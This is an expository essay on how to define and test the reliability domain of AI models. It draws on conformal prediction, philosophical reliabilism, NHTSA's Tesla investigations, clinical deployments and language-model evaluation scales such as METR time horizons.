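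Split conformal prediction is a standard method with the average guarantee. Researchers train a model on part of the data and measure its errors on the rest. With 99 held-out patients, they sort the errors by size and take the 95th smallest as the margin on either side of each new prediction. A new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it falls within the margin at least 95% of the time. This works with any model because a poor one gets wider margins.

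Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for every input. When inputs vary continuously, a new patient's combination of values almost certainly never occurred in the data. Without assumptions, patients with those exact values could respond quite differently from everyone else, and the data would look the same. To be right in that case too, the method would have to give infinitely wide ranges on average.

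Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, that the guarantee hold for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. They proved that this doesn't help much. If the permitted error rate in each group is α, no method can do essentially better than reducing the average error rate to αδ. To guarantee 95% for every group of at least 10% of patients, the ranges would have to be right for 99.5% of patients overall, so they would usually have to be much wider.

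The reason is that, if any group is allowed, someone could collect all the cases the method gets wrong and add just enough others to reach the required size. If the overall error rate is e, the error rate in this group is e/δ, the same limit as for a cell under an average. The group's error rate stays within α only if e is at most αδ. For the traffic-sign classifier, a 3% tolerance in every group that makes up at least 5% of use would require an overall error rate of at most 0.15%. About 2,000 tests without an error could support that claim, but the classifier's error rate of 2.9% is far too high.

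The groups in this argument are artificial, since no doctor would define a group as the patients whose predictions are wrong. If researchers instead choose a limited number of groups in advance, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35, they can get useful guarantees by calculating a separate margin for each group from its own held-out cases. If a patient belongs to several groups, the method Barber and colleagues propose uses the widest margin.

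The number of groups can even be infinite if their shapes are simple enough for the amount of data. A natural choice is all groups of patients similar to a given patient, with similarity measured as distance. The data needed for this choice increase with the number of values that describe each input. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. With 1,000 pictures for training and calculating the margins, a slightly stricter version of the guarantee for all groups of nearby pictures can be essentially no better than the demand for αδ overall.

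Later work extends what researchers can choose in advance. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers overlapping groups, including ones that depend on the correct answer as well as the input. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) keeps the average guarantee when the groups' shares differ between test and use, as they do for the traffic-sign classifier in the wet northern winter. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives guarantees for any change in the mix of inputs within a class that researchers specify beforehand.

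### What invalidates a bound

The binomial bound assumes that the tests are independent. The German traffic-sign collection has about 30 images of each physical sign, so 300 images may show only ten signs. If the classifier always gets either all or none of a sign's images right, the 300 images amount to ten tests, and a result with no errors supports an error rate of at most 26%, not 1%. In the blood-cell study, the 2.3 million measurements used to calculate the bounds came from 33 healthy donors, so they are much better evidence about differences between cells than about differences between people.

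Dependence also matters when a system combines answers from several images, because the same dirt on the lens can make them all wrong. If two answers each have a 10% chance of error, multiplying gives a 1% chance that both are wrong, but this holds only if the errors are independent. Groß and colleagues tried this multiplication and found that it made the system highly overconfident.

A bound also fails if evaluators choose the region because the model did well there on the same test data. They need to test the chosen region on new data or correct the bound for all the regions they considered.

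A bound established for one model doesn't carry over after retraining because, as Nessler and colleagues point out, small changes in training can produce a very different model. Developers who keep retraining until a version passes also get many chances to pass by luck. If each version's true error rate is just above the tolerance and each gets a fresh test, the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is about 50%. If developers reuse one test set instead, information about it can also leak into the training.

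Even a small addition around the model can make new tests necessary. O'Brien and colleagues capped the goal distance given to their robot's network just below the range where collisions had occurred. The cap changed the robot's behavior without changing the network, so they ran another 100,000 simulations. The collision rate fell from 5.47% to 0.007%. The success rate also rose to 95.19%, which they had not expected.

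Finally, as with the redesigned stop signs, the conditions within a cell can change while its name stays the same. A bound for "night rain" from tests on unlit country roads doesn't cover night rain in a city, where wet streets reflect headlights and shop signs, so evaluators have to test the classifier again on city images.

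## What should be done when the intended and measured domains disagree?

Developers can compare their test results with the domain they wrote down. The model may be unreliable or untested in a condition they meant it to handle, or reliable in one they never planned for. In the traffic-sign example, the tests support only clear days at a tolerance of 3%. The table shows what the developers know about the other conditions and a sensible first response to each.

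| Condition | Intended? | Test evidence | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night rain | Yes | 15 errors in 50 images | Retrain, and exclude it from the claim until a new test succeeds |
| Daytime rain | Yes | 6 errors in 150 images | Test more images |
| Daytime fog | Yes | None | Collect and label images |
| Snow | No | None | Test it if users want it |
| French signs | No | None | Check the car's location and warn the driver |

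Retraining the classifier for daytime rain would be premature because it may already be good enough there. A new test of 850 images would support the claim if the classifier made at most 17 errors. A classifier with a true error rate of 2% would pass that test only a little more than half the time, so the developers may prefer a larger test.

The developers need a better classifier to handle night rain. Until they have one, they can narrow the claim, or add a check that uses rain and light sensors to stop the classifier from answering in those conditions. With either option, the driver has to read the signs in night rain. In the wet northern winter, a claim limited to clear days would leave out 35% of the cases.

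If the developers test the classifier in snow and find it reliable, they can extend the claim to include snow. Before they do, they must check the rest of the car, since reading a stop sign in snow is of little use if the braking program is designed for dry roads.

### Should the plan or the results govern?

Developers write the intended domain before they know the test results, so they can't fit it to them. Suppose they instead choose the domain after testing a classifier that misreads 5% of signs at every distance. They sort the test images from the nearest sign to the farthest and end the domain just before the first error. Any classifier, however bad, has a perfect test record inside a domain chosen this way. On average the domain contains only 19 test images, but in about 8% of test sets it contains at least 50 (0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7%). A customer who reads "valid up to 40 metres" would take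 this for an engineering limit, although the classifier's error rate is the same on both sides of it.

Fresh test data would expose that trick, but not a boundary that excludes a real weakness. The companies whose facial analysis systems often misclassified women with darker skin in *Gender Shades* could have removed the fault on paper by declaring those women outside the domain. If the intended domain reflects what users need, such a result counts as a failure.

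However, the intended domain is not evidence of what the model can do. Designers can include conditions that the model handles poorly, such as night rain, and a driver who trusts their list will be misled. They can also leave out uses that the model handles well. The designers of the language model GPT-3 were apparently surprised by how many tasks it could do, and it would be odd to call a use unreliable just because nobody intended it when tests show the model is accurate.

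The intended domain should therefore determine what counts as a failure, and the measured domain should determine where people may rely on the model. Developers would permit use only where the two overlap, and would report the rest of the intended domain as a shortfall instead of deleting it. For example, they may drop night rain from the claim if customers can still see that they once promised it. To add snow, they must both test the model in it and make a dated change to the plan.

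This rule can be too cautious when the alternative to an unproven model is no service at all. If the classifier has not been tested in fog, fog stays out of the permitted domain even if the classifier misreads only 2% of signs in it. The remedy is to run the missing test quickly or to choose a tolerance that takes the alternative into account.

### Buijsman's local range

Philosophers have a related dispute about process reliabilism. This theory, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. To apply it, someone has to decide which cases "usually" covers. According to Grote and colleagues, Buijsman used classifiers to argue in 2023 that a local range of cases is enough.

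A person who can't see a picture might learn from a classifier that it shows a dog. But almost every classifier is unreliable across all possible inputs, which include random static, deliberately altered images and the odd poses that Alcorn and colleagues rendered. If we judged reliability over all of these, we would have to conclude that nobody can ever learn anything from a classifier. That seems wrong, so Buijsman infers that we should judge reliability over fewer cases.

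Buijsman argues against defining the process more narrowly, for example as "believing the classifier about ordinary photographs", because the person does exactly the same thing whatever the photograph looks like. If we divided the process by every factor that affects accuracy, each group would contain only right answers or only wrong ones. The range must not depend on where the process happens to succeed. Someone who multiplies by adding gets 2 × 2 right, but nobody would call the method reliable "for 2 × 2".

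Buijsman then rejects three ways of fixing the range:

- The training data may omit perfectly normal cases, such as a stop sign with tape on it.
- Designers may intend too much or too little.
- "Normal circumstances" may include cases where the model fails. Almost all faces are normal, but a face classifier may be accurate only for some of them.

His own proposal starts from the case at hand. Let x be the input and c the classifier's answer. The relevant error rate is then roughly

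P(f(X) ≠ Y | X is similar to x, and f(X) = c or Y = c).

The second condition restricts the range to cases where the classifier gives the answer c or should have given it. Suppose the classifier labels the image at hand "stop", and 100 images resemble it. These include 40 stop signs the classifier recognises, eight it misses, and two other signs it mistakes for stop signs. It labels the remaining 50 correctly. The error rate is 10% over all 100 images, but 20% over the 50 that involve "stop". Including the misses makes sense for judging whether the classifier can recognise stop signs. Someone who has just received the answer "stop" may care more about the 42 times it gives that answer, of which only two (4.8%) are wrong.

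Buijsman also requires that the success not be due to luck. In a well-known example, Fortuna believes that every yellow building is a barn, and she happens to be in a region where this is true and many of the other buildings are fake barns. Her method works there by luck. A classifier's success is usually not luck in this sense, because training adjusted it to similar cases.

The pneumonia models that Zech and colleagues studied are a hard case for this requirement. Their success at the hospitals that supplied the data also came from training, but it depended partly on recognising the hospital, and that clue could stop working when the hospital bought a new scanner. Buijsman leaves a full account of "non-accidental" to later work.

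The larger difficulty is deciding who chooses the measure of similarity. If an engineer compares photographs pixel by pixel, an upright bus and the same bus on its side count as very different, while two different signs against the same sky count as similar. Buijsman limits the range to plausible changes, so someone also has to decide whether an overturned bus is plausible.

The width of the range matters just as much. For a photograph from a rainy night, the error rate is 30% if only other images of night rain count as similar, 10.5% if all rainy images count, and 2.9%, which is within the tolerance, if the whole test set counts. For simplicity, these figures ignore the condition on answers. Buijsman says the range should be reasonably large but not too large, and gives no number. Here too, a developer who sets the width after seeing the results can therefore choose one that brings the error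 rate within the tolerance.

Engineers could prevent this by fixing the measure and the width before the test. The range would then be a design decision, but a better one than a list of conditions where they hope the model will work, because it would apply equally to cases nobody thought to list. They would still need data, since a narrow range around one photograph may contain few or no tested images.

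### Testing as a contract

Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, describe testing as a contract between people and a model. If the model is accurate enough on held-out data, people agree to use it elsewhere. The paper calls the contract "a posteriori" because it takes effect after the test. The contract depends on the new settings resembling the tested ones, which the test can't establish.

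The model generalises from its training examples to new ones, and people generalise from settings where the model has worked to settings they haven't seen. The model's test accuracy carries over to a new town only if this second inference is correct for that town. In the stop-sign calculation by Kläs and colleagues, the second inference is implicit in q, the probability that an input comes from outside the intended scope, and tests inside the scope do not determine q.

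Justifying the second inference by the track record is circular. The classifier has worked in nine of the last ten towns, but concluding that it will probably work in the next assumes that the next town resembles the earlier ones, which is what needs to be shown. Statistical theory doesn't remove the circularity, because its guarantees start from the same kind of assumption, for example that all the cases are random draws from one distribution.

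The objection also affects computational reliabilism, the view that people may trust a model with a history of correct outputs. Its supporters add safeguards, including formal checks, tests under varied conditions and expert judgement. Grote and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that the view presupposes a field with settled standards for using evidence, and introducing a model can unsettle those standards. Judges, for instance, still disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate of risk.

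Spelda and Stritecky propose to give up the claim that a model will be reliable and to claim only that people are using the best available method given the record so far. They adopt a strategy from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz that averages the predictions of m competing methods. After n rounds, a method with s successes gets the weight

e^(ηs), where η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)).

Suppose there are two methods and, after 100 rounds, one has 80 successes and the other 70. Then η is about 0.23, and the first method gets 91% of the total weight. The strategy's success rate can fall behind that of the best method by at most

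1.78 × √(ln m / n).

With two methods, the limit is 15 percentage points after 100 rounds and 1.5 after 10,000. It holds however the environment changes, as long as the loss for each prediction lies between 0 and 1 and averaging two predictions never gives a loss greater than the average of their losses.

This avoids the circularity, but the strategy only does about as well as the best method, which may not be good enough. If the best method misreads 30% of signs in night rain, the strategy misreads about as many, far above a tolerance of 3%. It also works only if people learn the right answer after each round, and drivers and clinics often don't.

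The circularity objection applies to bridges and medicines as much as to classifiers, so it gives no special reason to distrust tests of machine learning. It is useful in practice as a reminder to state the assumption that the data in use will resemble the test data, and to check it while the model is in use. That assumption failed in two well-documented cases.

### Driver assistance beyond the manual

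Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts to the car ahead. It is a "Level 2" system, which means the driver must supervise it constantly. Its intended domain therefore includes a condition on the driver as well as conditions on the road. The owner's manual warned of limitations in some environments, including on roads other than limited-access highways and when rain, snow or ice reduced grip or visibility.

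The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in August 2021 after cars on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles at accident scenes. For NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), investigators reviewed 191 crashes and excluded 85 that had outside causes or too little information. In about a quarter of the remaining 106, the main factor appeared to be an environment the manual warned about.

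The investigation closed in April 2024 with NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which covers 956 crashes. Investigators sorted 467 of them into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to react to.
- In 145, the car left the road where there was little grip, such as on wet roads.
- In 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road.

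Investigators can't tell from these counts how dangerous Autopilot was in each condition without also knowing how far people drove with it on wet roads. The number of crashes is also uncertain. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla for the most part automatically received data only from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

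Keeping Autopilot to the recommended roads would not have prevented all the crashes. The 2022 analysis included 16 collisions with emergency or road maintenance vehicles, all on controlled-access highways. The condition most clearly not met was that the driver pay attention. Where video was available, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the later analysis, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data to measure this.

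The cars monitored the driver's attention only indirectly, by checking for hands on the steering wheel, and a person can hold the wheel while looking elsewhere. In 37 of 43 crashes with detailed records, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before impact. Most drivers in the crashes at emergency scenes appeared to comply with the monitoring system, yet none of the 11 with detailed data took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

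NHTSA concluded that weak monitoring of drivers, in a system that was easy to switch on and whose steering seemed confident, had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what Autopilot could do. Unlike the other systems NHTSA tested, Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched Autosteer off when the driver steered, which could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. NHTSA also held that misuse doesn't rule out a defect, particularly if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse. A warning in a manual is therefore a weak limit on use if the system still runs when drivers ignore it.

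Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023 and updated their software. The changes listed in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) included larger warnings, closer monitoring just after activation and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. Tesla also made the attention requirements stricter near traffic controls when Autopilot was used off the highway, but it didn't confine Autopilot to highways. By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the vehicles had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

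NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry on the day it closed the first. The agency had found 20 crashes in updated cars, spread over the same three groups. Those crashes alone can't show that the update failed, since again nobody had published the distance driven. But the regulator's test centre also found that the update made no difference to when warnings began if the cabin camera was covered. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the follow-up extends to use "in environments the system is not designed for".

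### The Thai clinics

A check on conditions can also be too strict. Emma Beede and colleagues observed such a case in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Nurses in 11 Thai clinics photographed the retinas of people with diabetes, and a Google system checked the photographs for signs of disease. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) because they fell below its standard of image quality.

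The clinics were busy, and few had a room that staff could darken to widen patients' pupils. Nurses therefore took many photographs in conditions that the quality standard didn't allow for. Under the original protocol, patients without a result had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Some nurses were frustrated because they thought the refused photographs were readable.

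The 21% is a share of images, not patients. If every patient had one photograph of each eye and no retakes, between 21% and 43% of patients had at least one image refused.

The developers had intended the system for ordinary clinics, but the quality check restricted it to the clinics' better photographs. This kept the error rate down among the answers the system gave, but left some patients without an answer. To find out whether the check was too strict, specialists could grade the rejected photographs and compare their grades with the answers the system would have given. If most of those answers were correct, the developers could relax the standard. If not, the clinics would need darker rooms or the model would need training on poorer images. Meanwhile, the team changed the protocol so that a specialist looked at the rejected photographs before any patient had to travel.

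### Monitoring conditions in use

Operators can measure some conditions directly, such as a car's position or the camera model recorded in an image file. For others, such as attention or pregnancy, they need to ask a person or use a substitute measurement, which itself needs testing. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs can also warn about conditions that nobody listed.

The number of refusals over time can also show that conditions differ from those expected. Suppose a clinic expects its system to refuse 5% of photographs. If that rate were right and the photographs were independent, the chance of 12 or more refusals in the first 100 would be less than 1 in 200. A clinic that saw 21 refusals could conclude within days that its conditions were different, without knowing whether any diagnosis was wrong. Someone has to check a random sample of the system's answers to detect errors in them.

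When a system leaves its domain, it needs a safe state. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) points out that switching to another configuration is sometimes enough, and describes a network of battery-powered sensors that normally transmits at low power. When radio interference rises, a controller switches the network to high power. The network still delivers its data, but its lifetime falls from 5–8 years to 1–3 years. Similarly, a car could slow down in fog, if tests support its performance at the lower speed.

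If no configuration covers the new conditions, the system has to stop or hand over to a person, and a handover takes time. At 110 km/h a car travels about 31 metres a second, so a warning one second before it reaches an obstacle is nearly useless. The monitor has to react when visibility starts to fall, before the classifier stops detecting the car ahead.

NHTSA's later inquiry into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver assistance system, concerns such a monitor. The system relies only on cameras and includes software that should detect when their view is poor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne obscurants. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system either didn't detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's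 answers revealed other crashes in similar environments, in which the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A monitor that uses the same cameras as the model can fail at the same time as the model. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of foggy scenes and the model fails in 20% of them. If the failures are independent, the model fails without a warning in 2% of foggy scenes. If the scenes the monitor misses are those with the thickest fog, where the model always fails, this rises to 10%. A monitor that uses a different kind of sensor is less likely to fail when the model does. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that other makers of automated vehicles add lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

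In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. The analysis will examine Tesla's updated visibility monitor and six more incidents (NHTSA, 2026). *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reported that a separate investigation, into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, covered 2.9 million vehicles and 62 complaints.

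### Repeating the cycle

Designers rarely get the boundary right the first time. Ratti and Zuchowski compare the process of finding it to drug development in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*. Researchers vary the dose, the schedule and the type of patient until they find the values at which a drug helps most and the limits beyond which it stops being useful. The drug's maker thus delivers a molecule with information about when it works.

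Ratti and Zuchowski want a similar package for each model. It would record the "boundaries of reliability", including who should use the model, on what equipment and with what data. It would also record the performance measures, the intended uses and the evidence that the model can achieve them. The package should make the model work within its stated conditions and let people elsewhere judge whether their own conditions are close enough. From such a package for the retinal system, the Thai clinics could have learned how dark a room they needed.

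For the traffic-sign classifier, the developers would start with the written domain and test the classifier in each of its conditions. After the failure in night rain, they would retrain it and test it again on images they hadn't used before. They would then publish the overlap of the intended and measured domains, monitor the conditions on the road, and use the refusals and audited errors to decide what data to collect next. Each round uses up test data, so developers need to plan at the start for several test sets.

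Models differ from drugs in that developers keep updating them, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same after approval. Weyns and Andersson describe the domain of an extended system as the union of the old domain and the new part, but they note that other changes can alter or remove areas of the domain. Retraining a classifier can have these effects unintentionally, as in the following invented example.

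| Condition | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1% | 2.4% |
| Daytime rain | 4% | 2.8% |
| Night rain | 30% | 11% |
| **Overall, on the test mix** | **2.9%** | **2.9%** |

The overall error rate hasn't changed. At a tolerance of 3%, the new version's measured domain now includes daytime rain. But a customer with a tolerance of 2%, who could use the old version on clear days, can't use the new one at all. Developers who retest only the conditions they tried to improve would miss this loss. Each version needs its own measured domain, even if the intended domain stays the same.

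Operators also need to know which version each machine is running. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* for the Autopilot recall lists the affected component as all versions of Autosteer before the one containing the remedy. In the visibility inquiry, Tesla told NHTSA that its updated monitor might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed in the cars. By March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released that update or which cars had received it.

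## Can a general-purpose language model have a reliability domain?

A traffic-sign classifier has one task and a fixed set of answers. A general-purpose language model takes any text and replies with text, so people can use it to translate a contract, add two numbers or plan a holiday. Its developers did not choose these tasks in advance, and they rarely say where its answers are accurate. Their usage rules forbid certain purposes, such as writing malicious software, but these rules don't help someone who wants to know whether the model translates contracts correctly.

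Each part of the definition of a reliability domain is harder to pin down for a general-purpose language model. Nobody has a list of conditions that covers every possible text. Tasks often have more than one correct answer, since many different summaries of a report can be good. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) ask how anyone would assess whether a summary is correct, especially automatically. Unlike a fixed classifier, which always gives an image the same label, a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Its error rate therefore has to average over repeated answers as well as over questions.

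### A domain for each application

Mock and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to write an equivalent of the operational design domain for a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Testers would need evidence about an open-ended number of tasks in an unlimited number of settings. They also couldn't set a tolerance for errors, because it depends on the use. If a program recognises people in camera images, its mistakes are acceptable when it only switches on a porch light, but not when a driverless train relies on it.

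They propose defining a domain for each application that uses the model. A company with a chatbot for faulty internet connections can state which questions the chatbot should answer, and exclude requests for cake recipes. Their example for a language model is a puzzle in which a short text describes what happens to a coin, and the model has to work out whether heads or tails is on top. The domain contains texts with at most two flips, so a text with three flips is outside it.

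The coin puzzle suits this approach unusually well because every text has one right answer, anyone can count the flips, and a program could generate as many random test cases as the testers want. The limit of two flips is still only an intended domain, because the model might also handle three flips or make mistakes with two.

In most applications, the inputs are less clearly defined. Customers describe faults in their own words, and a message about a dead connection may really be about an unpaid bill. The company can't set the domain's boundary by listing every possible message, but it can test the chatbot on a random sample of its own customers' messages. It has to repeat the test whenever the supplier releases a new version of the model, and it may have little say in when that happens.

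Recent tests suggest that evaluators can sometimes describe where a model is weak within one application. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy on structured multiple-choice questions, with no detectable difference between the two languages tested. The errors were concentrated in questions that required Bayesian probability and in topics where the science is still changing. A teacher using such a model could exclude both groups, but would need to know the error rate in each, not just its share of the errors. Different models also gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so asking a second model would be a weak check. According to the study, these scores should not be treated as evidence of reliability in a clinic.

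### Errors on easy questions

People often guess a model's domain from how difficult tasks are. If it can add 50-digit numbers, they expect it to add 4-digit ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, using five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a list.

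For each kind of task, they found a measure that matched people's sense of difficulty, such as the number of letters in an anagram. They converted each measure to a scale from 0 to 100 that gives the percentage of people expected to fail. They also phrased each task in 15 ways, because a model might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed at "3913 + 92 =".

All the models did worse as difficulty rose, so human expectations of difficulty were of some use. Larger models and those with extra training in following instructions were right more often. But the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 came mainly on medium and hard questions, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the easiest level. The researchers concluded that there was no range of difficulty in which errors were unlikely. On science questions, though, GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. If an error rate of a few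 per cent is acceptable, that range might count as a reliability domain, but there was little like it on the other tasks.

The words "less reliable" in the title refer largely to a change in what the models did when they couldn't answer. Older models often gave a response that didn't answer the question, while newer ones gave a plausible wrong answer. In a hypothetical example, an old model gets 30 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and doesn't answer the other 50, while a new one gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The new model is right twice as often, and 40% of the answers each model gives are wrong. But the new model's users receive twice as many wrong answers, which they have to notice.

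In a second experiment, people checked the models' answers and often accepted wrong ones. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only tasks on which both the models and the checkers made few enough errors for safe use.

These results cover older models, from 2020 to 2023, and the study left out models that use tools, such as a calculator, or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Newer models fail less often on easy questions, but some still fail too often for a strict tolerance. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, got 7.5% of the single-lookup questions wrong in the audit by Repantis and colleagues. That result doesn't show how often the largest current models make such mistakes.

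### Rating what a task demands

A single difficulty score can't show why a task is hard, so a team with the same lead researcher rated each task on 18 scales in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General abilities | attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; forming concepts; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing the limits of one's knowledge; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
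| Knowledge | applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty | how unusual the task is; how long a competent person needs for it |

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 can meet a demand at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. For example, in one classic puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble without Sally knowing, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth value measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a question with four options.

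Rating thousands of questions by hand would be slow, so the researchers wrote instructions with examples for every level and had the language model GPT-4o apply them to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people checked 900 of the ratings. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where more than 0.7 counts as good. All five had co-written the paper, so people who didn't help develop the scales might agree less. The researchers also haven't yet tested whether the levels match the proportions of people who can solve the questions.

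They then ran 15 models on all the questions and fitted a curve for each model and scale:

P(success | demand d) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(d − a))).

Here a is the model's ability, the demand at which it succeeds half the time, and s is how steeply its success rate falls around that point. For each scale, the researchers used only questions whose demands on the other scales were no higher than on that one, to keep other difficulties from distorting the curve.

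The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) reports an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge for Llama-3.1-405B. The model's average accuracy on the questions used to fit the curve was 62%. If testers added many copies of the hardest questions, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. Ability measured from a fitted curve therefore doesn't depend on the mix of cases a tester chooses, as average accuracy does.

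Ability is not the boundary of a reliability domain, however, because few uses allow a 50% error rate. For a tolerance ε, the highest acceptable demand is

d = a − ln((1 − ε)/ε) / s.

Two models with the same ability can have very different reliability domains. For example, if both have an ability of 4.3 but their curves have invented slopes of 1 and 3, then at a tolerance of 10% the model with the shallower curve is reliable up to a demand of 2.1, and the other up to 3.6. At a tolerance of 3%, the limits fall to 0.8 and 3.1.

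Real results confirm that a task's demands must stay some margin below the model's ability. Zhou and colleagues estimate the quantitative reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, at 4.5. A typical question in GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, demands only 2. The model still gets 9.5% of GSM8K wrong, although some of those questions may be harder than the typical one or have a faulty answer key. On OlymMATH Hard, where demands reach 4 or 5, its accuracy falls to 13.3%. Both benchmarks are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning, so listing "mathematical reasoning" as a condition would be nearly useless.

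### Predicting success on new tasks

The ratings can also predict whether a model will succeed on a new question. For each model, the researchers trained a random forest that takes the 19 values for a question and returns a probability of success. The table shows the forests' average performance across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate models. AUC measures how well the predictions rank successes above failures. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates.

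| Where the new questions came from | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the training data | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

For comparison, the researchers trained a language model to predict success directly from the text of each question. It matched the random forest on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and also dropped more than the random forest's on new benchmarks. The ratings seem to carry over better because they describe features that very different questions share.

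An AUC of 0.75 is useful for choosing between models but modest for deciding whether to trust one answer, because the predictor ranks a success and a failure in the wrong order a quarter of the time. According to the preprint, the loss on new benchmarks was greatest for reasoning models, at 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. That is a concern because reasoning models were the strongest in the study. The researchers attribute the losses mainly to gaps in the data, which contained few very hard questions and didn't cover all combinations of demands.

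The calibration error also has to be small relative to the tolerance. An error of 4 percentage points is fine for someone who needs to know whether a model succeeds about 60% or 80% of the time, but with a 3% tolerance it could determine whether the model is accepted or rejected. The calibration error is also an average over all predictions, so it doesn't show how accurate the predictions near 100% are, and a strict domain would be defined by those predictions.

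Two questions with the same ratings get the same prediction, even if the wording of one makes the model fail. For example, "Add 3913 and 92" and "3913 + 92 =" would presumably receive identical ratings. The scales also cover only text. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and Zhou and colleagues accept that they will need higher levels and harder questions for later models.

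It's also unclear how many scales are necessary. In the preprint, six scales predicted success about as well as the full set. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models shared. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so a profile of 18 abilities probably contains less information about a model than 18 independent measurements would. This doesn't refute the 18 scales, because tasks can still be hard for different reasons.

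Zeng and Papailiopoulos's own method predicts a missing benchmark score with a typical error of 4.6 points, and gives a 90% interval and an estimate of how far to trust the prediction. The method can save testers money, but it predicts averages, and they point out that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails. *Scales++* (2025) offers another saving by using 16 of the demand scales to select a small set of test questions to stand in for a large one.

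### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a single condition, the time a skilled person needs for a task. It fits a curve of a model's success against the logarithm of that time and reports the "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate. Most of the tasks involve software. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR measured a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

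These two points determine the rest of the curve. If t is the human time in minutes,

P(success | t) = 1 / (1 + (t/289)^0.585).

| Tolerance | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | 27 minutes |
| 10% | about 7 minutes |
| 3% | about 45 seconds |

The last two rows are calculated from the curve, not measured by METR, and should be read as rough estimates because, at such high success rates, a few faulty tasks or a slightly different curve could change them greatly. But they show how misleading the headline figure is for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

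The boundary also depends on the tests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a revised set of tasks and put the same model's 50% horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. These tasks may therefore be unable to locate the 50% boundary for the strongest models.

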